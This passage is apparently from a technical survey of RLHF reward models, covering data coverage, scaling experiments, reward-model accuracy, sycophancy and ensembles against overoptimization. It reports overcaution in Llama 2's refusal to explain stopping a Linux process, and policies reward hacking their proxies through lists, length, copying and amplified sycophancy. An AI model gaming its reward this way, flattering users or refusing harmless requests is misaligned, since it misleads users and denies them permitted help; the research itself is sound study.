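Pessimism, the cautious method, subtracts a margin from each answer's score. The less the comparisons cover an answer, the larger the margin. If scores are measured relative to C, the margin for A stays large because it depends on the first feature. The margin for D shrinks as labels on A and B accumulate, so with enough data the policy picks D.

The linear theory only partly carries over to neural networks. Zhu and colleagues extend the error bound to nonlinear reward models, but the extended bound includes an error that more comparisons can't remove. Developers also can't easily compute the margins for a large network. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism, but it is a crude one because it depends on how probable an answer was under the starting model, not on whether anyone compared similar answers. This may partly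 explain why the penalty did no more than early stopping in Gao and colleagues' runs.

Later work supports the emphasis on coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in some cases the shortfall of best-of-$n$ is at least about $0.17\sqrt{n}$ times the reward model's error, so taking 100 times as many samples can make the shortfall ten times larger. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) examines datasets whose preferred answer is the best of several samples. It concludes that the choice of comparisons matters, not just the quality of the preferred answers. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) names limited coverage and the mismatch between the data and the target policy as fundamental challenges for reinforcement learning from any fixed dataset.

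### Prompts, labels and votes

Two large experiments seem to disagree about whether RLHF benefits from more data. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Does RLHF Scale?* that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining. When they trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily, but scores on mathematics and coding tests improved early and then levelled off.

The prompts in this experiment had no human labels, so the result does not measure the return to preference data. The policy trained on them while the reward model stayed fixed. Under the square-root-log law, one would expect a plateau when the policy keeps moving while $M$ stays the same. Hou and colleagues suspect that the cause is either errors in the reward model or the optimisation method. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a similar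 result for prompts. Using 20% or 50% of the newly collected prompts instead of 10% made the policy worse, perhaps because good prompts were scarce.

Hou and colleagues found that their reward model kept improving as they gave it more data. They used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, labelled as correct or incorrect, and measured how often best-of-$n$ chose a correct answer. Training on five solutions to every question worked better than training on 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions, although both used 55,000 labels. This fits the case for covering more prompts, though correctness labels are much less noisy than human preferences.

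Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built a far larger dataset of 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, by treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass through the pairs and tracked the loss on other test sets.

The results depended on the kind of test. On pairs where one answer contained a planted error or missed the question, the loss fell steadily at every model size. On mathematics, coding and knowledge questions, only the largest model improved consistently. On tests of people's or GPT-4's overall preferences, more votes didn't help at any size. This is partly because the models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while some of the judges continued to reward both. After correcting for style, the largest model did better than the middle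 one on most of these tests, but more votes still brought no improvement.

The experiments therefore measured different things:

| Experiment | What increased | What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, policy | Unlabelled prompts | The policy's test scores | Early rise, then a plateau |
| Hou and colleagues, reward model | Correctness labels | Best-of-$n$ accuracy in mathematics | Continued rise |
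| Wang and colleagues | Forum votes | The reward model's loss on other test sets | Improvement on errors and facts, none on taste |
| Aouad and colleagues | Simulated comparisons | Peak gold reward | Slow, continued rise |

A reward model that improves with more labels is consistent with a policy that stops improving when its reward model is fixed. The flat results on taste are more worrying for developers who hope to replace paid labels with votes, because taste is where they most need a reward model. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on taste depends more on better annotation than on more votes.

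Votes were still useful for training reward models before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter reward models on three preference datasets, with and without this earlier training, and tested how well the models predicted users' choices on a chatbot-comparison site.

| Fine-tuning data | Without votes | With votes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 comparisons | 64.8% | 66.7% |
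| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Without the votes, moving from the smallest dataset to one more than 100 times larger added 3.4 percentage points. Adding the votes to the smallest dataset gained 1.9 points, more than half as much, with no new paid comparisons. The datasets also differ in content and quality, so size doesn't explain the whole gap. In a separate test with 800,000 pairs, a reward model trained only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board predicted the same users' choices as well as one trained on the whole site (62.9% against 62.8%). In terms of the square-root-log law, comparisons on one subject can have a fairly high $p$ for others.

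## Does reward-model quality set a ceiling on alignment?

Better comparisons are worth paying for only if a better reward model leads to a better policy. Most work on RLHF takes this for granted. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for instance, starts from the view that the reward model limits the quality of the result. In its strong form, this view holds that reward-model quality sets a ceiling on how closely RLHF can align a language model with what people want. The argument has two premises:

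1. During RLHF, the policy learns what people prefer only through the reward model.
2. Optimisation improves true quality only where the reward model ranks the policy's own answers correctly.

If both hold, the quality of the reward model bounds the gain.

The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty supports the first premise. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model's score. For two answers to the same prompt, the formula gives

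$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\; e^{\,(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)/\beta}$$

If the reward model gives both answers the same score, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, however strongly people prefer one. The second premise is too strong, although it fits what happens in overoptimization.

The phrase "alignment ceiling" comes from Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling*, which argues that developers wrongly treat three things as one: how well the reward model fits its data, how high the policy's reward climbs, and how good the finished model is. They call this problem objective mismatch, a term from model-based reinforcement learning, where a more accurate model of the environment doesn't always lead to better control. DPO merges reward-model training and policy optimization, but the choice of preference data and the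 final evaluation can still go wrong. As a position paper, *The Alignment Ceiling* shows where the ceiling argument might fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

### Accuracy and separation

Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual measure of quality, often peaks at 60 to 75%, according to Lambert and Calandra. Part of the shortfall comes from the labels. If labellers pick the better answer 84% of the time, as estimated earlier for InstructGPT, a perfect reward model would match only 84% of their choices. A reward model that matches 72.4% of them, as InstructGPT's did for familiar labellers, picks the truly better answer with a probability $q$ given by

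$$0.84\,q + 0.16\,(1-q) = 0.724 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.83$$

This assumes that the model's errors are independent of the labellers' errors.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the starting policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 0.5$. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, in the right order. The ideal policy weights them by $e^0$, $e^{0.02}$ and $e^{0.04}$, so its average true reward is 1.01, barely above the starting value of 1. Another reward model scores them 0, 2 and 1.9, which reverses the top two. The weights are then 1, 54.6 and 44.7, and the average true reward is 1.44. The less accurate reward model leads to a better policy because it scores the worst answer far below the other two.

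Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 turns them into the true rewards and raises the average to 1.85. Dividing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by 100 has the same effect, because only the ratio of score to $\beta$ matters.

| $\beta$ | Right order: 0, 0.01, 0.02 | Top pair reversed: 0, 2, 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 0.005 | 1.85 | 1.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the first policy approaches the best answer, while the second approaches the middle one. The second model is already close to its own maximum at $\beta = 0.5$. If both policies can move 0.36 nats from the start, the correctly ordered model scores 1.66 and the other scores 1.44. The gap widens under best-of-4, to 1.79 against 1.17, because best-of-$n$ uses only the order in which a model ranks the answers.

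Rescaling fully answers the objection in this example, but real reward models are harder to fix. Scores of 0, 1.99 and 2 are in the right order and well spread out, yet they yield only 1.49 at $\beta = 0.5$ because the top two are nearly tied. A reward model can also separate answers well on one prompt and poorly on the next, which no single scaling factor corrects. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, handles these differences by dividing the rewards for each prompt's answers by their standard deviation, but this also magnifies noise when the answers are about equally good.

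### Speed and height

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even an accurate reward model slows training if it gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's answers to a prompt. They call the variance of these scores the reward variance. The time needed for a fixed improvement is at least proportional to the average of this variance across prompts, raised to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in the average raises the lower bound on training time tenfold.

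They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of on-policy comparisons and comparisons of other models' answers, and made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training the policy. The table shows three of the five trained proxies, the compressed gold reward, and the original gold reward.

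| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half on-policy data | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on no on-policy data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers.

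Those correlations are based on six reward models, one of which the team built to have perfect accuracy but low reward variance. Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy won't necessarily correlate negatively with improvement in other sets of reward models. Among the five trained proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made some proxies better than others.

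Accuracy mattered more in longer runs. Gold reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on a proxy than when it was trained on the gold reward itself, and it could then fall. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the gold reward didn't rise to match. Low variance therefore seems mainly to slow the policy's improvement, while misranking limits how high its gold reward can get. The distinction matters less to a developer who can train for only a few epochs.

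Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions at length, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, each saved at different points in its own training. They suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting. But they measured accuracy on test data, where overfitting usually lowers it.

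Their measure of success is also weak. The policies were scored by three other reward models with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, about the same as the best of the reward models under test. A policy may score worse simply because these models detect its faults and miss those of other policies. Reward variance doesn't consistently explain the result either. On relevance, the reward model behind the best policy gave more varied scores than the most accurate one, but on factuality its scores varied less. The result is a reason to doubt accuracy as a measure of reward-model quality, but it gives little reason to prefer an inaccurate reward model.

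### Errors that help

The second premise fails even in the three-answer example. Suppose the worst, middle and best answers get scores of 0.1, 0 and 2, so the worst outranks the middle one. At $\beta = 0.5$, these scores give an average true reward of 1.94, higher than the 1.85 that the true rewards give. The error helps because it moves probability away from the middle answer, and most of that probability goes to the best one. The drawback is that the policy also moves further from its starting point.

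*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proved that some reward-model errors can save an unlimited amount of training time. Policy-gradient training raises an answer's probability in proportion to both how far its reward exceeds the current average and how probable the answer already is. If a mediocre answer starts out much more probable than the best one, its probability grows faster and soon approaches 100%. The policy then hardly ever writes anything else and can stay stuck for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this.

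In their simulations, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. With these true rewards, the policy stalled at the mediocre answer. When the team lowered the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. The proof assumes exact gradients and a single prompt, but the mechanism also appeared in simulations with sampled gradients.

Shang and colleagues also describe errors that hardly matter, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes. This holds only for a limited amount of training, because with enough optimisation a rare answer with a very high score can come to dominate the policy's output, as in the earlier example of a phrase that earned an enormous reward.

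### What a benchmark score predicts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a benchmark for reward models predicts how useful those models are. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. On most, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

The benchmark predicted best-of-$n$ performance well. The team used each of 113 reward models to pick one of 16 answers to each question in seven other tests, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual recall. The correlation between benchmark score and average result on those tests was 0.87.

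They also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, all starting from the supervised version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters. Before PPO, this starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine with the policy's lineage and training prompts | 50–69 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones with the same lineage and prompts | 6–42 | 38.0–56.4 |
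| Two with the same lineage but other training prompts | 66–67 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69–73 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 20 points on the benchmark, but their policies finished within 1.2 points of each other. The lowest scorer of the nine, trained for three epochs at a high learning rate, still produced a policy that scored 60.2. The reward model with the highest score of all 17 raised the policy by only 0.4 points, even though its lineage was not very distant. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct derive from the same pretrained model.

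The flat top row shows only that something other than reward-model quality was limiting these runs, so it does not refute the ceiling. DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3, so the limit may have been the data, the starting policy or the tests. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model, which hides any decline after the peak. A developer without those test scores could easily train past the peak and end up with a worse model.

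Some researchers conclude that a good benchmark score is a "prerequisite" for good RLHF but not enough by itself. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of its policy the "proxy gap". That gap can be large. In *R-Align* (2026), two generative judges with similar accuracy on standard benchmarks were each used to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other's scores collapsed.

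### What the policy already knew

Even if reward-model quality limits the gain from RLHF, it doesn't cap how well the finished model behaves, because most of the good behaviour may come from elsewhere. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, the supervised model already scored 54.1, and PPO raised that to 60.7. A reward model that can't solve a mathematics problem may still score careful solutions higher, and so bring out an ability the policy already had. Lambert notes that training on preferences alone improves mathematical reasoning and coding.

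Even with this limit, reward-model quality matters. Pretraining gives a model many ways of answering, and preference training influences which of them users see. A bad reward model can also undo earlier progress. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained their three weak reward models on reversed preferences, and the worst of them lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0.

Reward-model quality also depends on pretraining, because developers build reward models from pretrained language models. In the same study, reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat much larger ones based on Llama at judging mathematics. Better pretraining can therefore raise both the policy's starting point and the limit on what RLHF adds.

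### Rewards that don't come from comparisons

The first premise is false for the full training of many current models, because they also learn from verifiable rewards and rubrics, neither of which requires a reward model trained on pairwise preferences.

Published recipes give the best indication of how common these signals are, though they can't give an industry-wide share. Lambert describes verifiable rewards as a general part of post-training, and the recipes mentioned earlier for Tülu 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 all use them. Developers' current spending on rubrics also suggests that these signals are common, but leading companies disclose too little to show how they divide training between rubrics, checks and preference models.

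Preference models are still used where no program can check the answer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for general-purpose reasoning models, compares reward models of different sizes for its RLHF stage. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best results on a chat benchmark that corrects for style. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. The 72-billion-parameter model kept answer lengths much more stable and also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition. Coding results differed by less than 1%. Reward-model quality therefore still mattered in this recipe, but much less for some skills than for others.

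Verifiable rewards are imperfect proxies too. Shang and colleagues point out that mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Partial credit causes another problem. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write responses that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that met both let it learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes usually worked.

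The earlier experiments showed that policies overoptimize rubrics as well. Adding such signals means the preference model is no longer the only scorer, but the policy still learns only distinctions that some scorer can make.

### A perfect copy of flawed labels

A reward model can also predict labellers' choices perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-studied case. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses it using a reward model with unlimited data and no fitting error, so any fault must come from the preferences themselves.

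Suppose 60% of labellers prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. A perfect Bradley-Terry reward model scores the agreeing answer higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The ideal policy then agrees 39% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 49% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.1$. A modest majority preference can therefore become nearly universal behaviour even when the reward model matches the labellers' preferences exactly. If the starting model agrees only 0.1% of the time, the same reward model at $\beta = 0.1$ raises that to about 5%, so a strong initial tendency to correct the mistake offers some protection.

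Whether optimisation increases sycophancy depends on the margins by which agreeing answers win or lose, as well as how many comparisons they win. Suppose a prompt has ten equally likely agreeing answers. Labellers prefer each of nine to the correction by 55 to 45, but reject the tenth, which is blatant flattery, by 99 to 1. The agreeing answers' average score is 0.28 below the correction's. With a very strong penalty, $\beta = 5$, the odds of agreement fall by about 2%. At $\beta = 1$ they rise by 10%, because the policy drops the blatant answer and keeps the other nine. A small test with weak optimisation could therefore suggest that the reward discourages sycophancy when stronger optimisation would increase it.

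Shapira and colleagues looked for this bias in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or challenge, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-$n$ made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

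On most prompts, the reward models scored correction above agreement. The researchers also told the model whether to agree or correct, so its answers may differ from those a policy would write without that instruction. A bias in the reward models doesn't prove a bias in the labels, because the reward models could have learned the labels inaccurately. An earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, which Shapira and colleagues cite, found more direct evidence that labellers were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

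*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes labellers' working conditions as another possible source of shared bias. As with other shared biases, neither collecting more labels nor checking that labellers agree would remove it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may hold the false belief an answer endorses. This is still a conjecture, but if it is right, much existing data would be affected, because Anthropic's crowdworkers judged replies in their own conversations. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps a policy from becoming more sycophantic than its starting model. In the 60-to-40 example, this penalty is 0.41, equal to the labellers' bias. Applying it requires a detector for answers that endorse false beliefs, and a policy could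 learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

Written instructions to labellers can have the same effect as a shared bias. Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Lambert and Calandra treated this as a symptom of objective mismatch. In his later book, Lambert says blaming the training method alone is inaccurate, because the developers' guidelines for the data also set the balance between safety and other goals. If the reward model had followed those guidelines more faithfully, the chat model might have refused more often.

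### The version that survives

The sizes of the errors matter, and so do the answers on which they occur. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward $r$, and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the reward model $\hat r$. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,r-\hat r\,] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\,\hat r - r\,]$$

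This follows because $\hat\pi$ scores at least as high as the best policy $\pi^*$ under the reward model. The shortfall can be large only if the reward model underrates answers from $\pi^*$, overrates answers from $\hat\pi$, or both. An ordinary held-out set may contain few answers of either kind.

The narrower, defensible claim is that, for a given starting policy and amount of optimisation, the improvement RLHF can draw from human comparisons depends on how well the reward model separates good answers from bad ones among those the policy can reach. "Good" here means what people want, which their labels may not reflect. This limit can change, because new comparisons of the current policy's answers can correct the scores that the policy has begun to exploit.

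The claim that reward-model quality limits alignment is true by definition if a good reward model just means one that produces a good policy. To make the claim useful, developers need to measure quality before they train the policy. Shang and colleagues tried to do this with a measure that ignores ranking errors that are harmless according to their theory. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4. A developer choosing between two decent reward models still has to train a policy with each and have people judge the answers.

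## Combining several reward models

Developers can't reliably tell from held-out comparisons which of several reward models will train the best policy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) optimised against five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The one with the highest held-out loss caused no overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one, so developers don't have to choose between them.

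### Why equally accurate models disagree

Suppose that in every labelled pair the better answer is both more accurate and longer. One reward model gives 2 points for accuracy, another gives 2 points for length, and a third gives 1 point for each. All three fit the labels equally well, but a long, wrong answer scores 0 from the first model, 2 from the second and 1 from the third. In this situation, called underspecification, the data allow many reward models that agree on familiar answers but differ on new ones. Arbitrary details of training, such as the order of the data, determine which one a developer gets.

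In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how far such models diverge. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size and task. On held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models (3 billion parameters) averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

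The models agreed much less when each picked the best of 64 summaries. Models with the same pretraining as the picker scored the gain over a random summary about 11% lower than the picker did, and models with different pretraining scored it 24% lower. Two models with the same pretraining chose the same summary 43% of the time, while two with different pretraining did so 26% of the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further. Anthropic's check with two reward models, each trained on half the preference data, may have understated the problem because both models had the same pretraining.

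### Rules for combining scores

The simplest rule is to take the mean. More cautious rules take the minimum, or subtract a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores. Suppose five reward models score two answers:

| Rule | Answer A: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Answer B: 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.6 | B |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2 | −0.6 | A |

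If the 9 is a mistake, the mean reduces its effect to a fifth but still picks the wrong answer. The minimum avoids overrating an answer as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it. But one low score can then rule out a good answer. Under the minimum, an answer with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1 loses to an answer with five 2s, even if the −1 is the mistake.

Taking the minimum score also requires the ensemble members to share a zero point. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set one, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

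None of these rules adds information about people's preferences, because every model in the ensemble learns from the same comparisons. An ensemble gets more from those comparisons by averaging out random variation in training. In the accuracy-and-length example, the mean gives 1 point both to a long, wrong answer and to a short, accurate one. That score is appropriately cautious, but only a new comparison of two such answers would show which one people prefer.

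### The optimistic result

Coste and colleagues used the gold-and-proxy design with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters generated two answers to each of about 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled them. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters for five epochs, and built each ensemble from five proxies with different fine-tuning seeds.

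With the 44-million-parameter proxies and up to 12,500 samples, best-of-$n$ reached a higher final gold score using ensembles than using the average single proxy, by up to 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance-penalised mean showed no overoptimization. The plain mean overoptimized with noisy labels but still ended well above the single proxies.

A percentage gain in reward is hard to interpret because the zero point is arbitrary. The gain looks more modest when measured by win rate. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensembles' picks higher than the single proxies' picks on about 58% of prompts. The table shows win rates for the smallest and largest proxies.

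| Proxy size | Optimisation | Mean | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-$n$ | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-$n$ | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The variance penalty mattered more under PPO, which can keep moving the policy towards outputs that one faulty ensemble member scores too highly. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean reward, but only about 20% when the reward included the penalty.

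Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing gold reward. With a single proxy, the penalty had to be 20 times stronger, which limited the policy's improvement. Four or five members worked better than three, and the gain added to those from larger proxies and more comparisons.

Coste and colleagues call their results strong, and by the gold model's scores they are, but the sample answers are less reassuring. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the policy trained against a single proxy wrote a long, repetitive answer. The policies optimised with cautious rules stayed more coherent, but their answers gave the distance to the same airport as 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles.

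### The less optimistic result

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, continuing helpful conversations from Anthropic's data, and writing news summaries that stay faithful to the article. The first two used human preference data. The third used a reward model trained to predict whether one text follows from another. Each ensemble had five members, which differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. They scored the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data.

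Ensembles helped more when their reward models differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. With the largest reward models used to pick the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean score of a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with the mean score of a pretraining ensemble. The rule for combining scores mattered less, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

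The reinforcement learning results on the conversation task show both the benefit and the limit of combining reward models. Each entry is the judge's average reward after training with the given KL penalty.

| Reward model | Size | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 220 million | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 220 million | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
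| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 220 million | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Single | 770 million | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 770 million | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 770 million | 1.50 | 2.10 | 2.29 |

Ensembling makes little difference when the penalty is strong. As the penalty weakens, the single models get worse first. At the weakest penalty, the small pretraining ensemble also gets worse, while the larger ensembles keep improving. Scores from a second judge, a prompted PaLM 2 model that was not trained on the preference data, showed more overoptimization than the first judge's scores, probably because the first judge shared some of the reward models' errors.

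Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific reward hacks in the policies' answers. On the conversation task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half the policy's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes it easier to avoid factual errors. The ensemble didn't prevent any of these changes, because all its members rewarded them.

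Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. The models often disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad, but they may agree about answers far from the training data because they extrapolate in the same way. Optimisation pushes the policy towards these distant answers.

### Why the conclusions differ

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models, but that ensembles alone don't stop overoptimization under reinforcement learning.

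The most important difference is probably the source of error. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the mistakes had no pattern for all the members to learn. Training for five epochs on flipped labels probably also gave each member many errors of its own, which averaging removes. Human labelers have consistent biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which every member can learn and exaggerate.

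The two studies also measured success differently. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the policies' writing directly with the human data, so they could find faults that a gold score would miss. For example, a gold reward model that gives lists high scores can't reveal that a policy overuses them. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at a fixed penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked rewards during training, when a policy may not yet have exploited everything it could at a given divergence.

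Pretraining seeds don't explain the disagreement. Coste and colleagues reached the more optimistic conclusion even though they varied only the fine-tuning seed, which produces less diversity than varying the pretraining seed.

### How many models an ensemble is worth

The value of another member depends on how much its errors overlap with the others'. Let $J$ reward models have errors $e_1,\dots,e_J$ on an answer, each with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the averaged error contains $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances:

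$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}$$

Averaging $N$ models with uncorrelated errors would give $\sigma^2/N$. Setting the two equal gives the effective size of the ensemble:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | 5 models count as | 50 models count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | none |
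| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.63 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the typical size of the error by 23%, and fifty reduce it by 29%. At a correlation of 0.2, five models reduce it more than any number of models could at 0.5. This is consistent with the advantage of varying the pretraining, although Eisenstein and colleagues didn't report error correlations in this form.

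Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this formula to optimisation. If the tails of the averaged error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, the error of the answer chosen by best-of-$n$ averages at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$. This bound is not guaranteed for heavy-tailed errors. Where it holds, it stays fixed if $\log n$ grows in inverse proportion to $v$. At a correlation of 0.5, a developer who would stop at 100 samples with one reward model could therefore go to about 2,150 with five and 8,300 with fifty, but no number of models would allow more than 10,000.

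*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also gives theoretical support for averaging reward models. It proves that if a proxy's scores are close to the true reward on the starting model's answers, gains on the proxy carry over to the true reward. It also derives a convergence rate for ensembles. But averaging more models brings the score closer to the true reward only to the extent that their errors cancel.

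### Errors that all members share

Suppose each member's error is $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all members and $u_j$ is specific to one member and independent of the other terms. Averaging $J$ members leaves an error variance of $\operatorname{Var}(c) + \operatorname{Var}(u)/J$. The variance between the members' scores is, on average, $\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$, which doesn't depend on $c$, so disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging already reduces.

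Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the scores can reveal the shared part of the error without outside evidence or further assumptions. If every reward model scores an answer at 3, its true quality may be 3 with no error, or 0 with a shared error of 3. More generally, adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

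The minimum and the deviation penalty therefore can't fix shared errors. In the example, both rules still give the answer a 3. A penalty on disagreement could even steer the policy towards such answers, because it doesn't lower the score of an overrated answer when the members agree on that score.

Afrin and Shihab also audited public reward models. An ensemble of four, from three model families, had an effective size of only about 1.5. In best-of-32 selection, using all four models instead of one reduced the overestimate of the selected answers' quality by 33% for one answer-writing model and 46% for another. The quality gap between the selected answer and the best available one shrank much less, by 10% and 16%.

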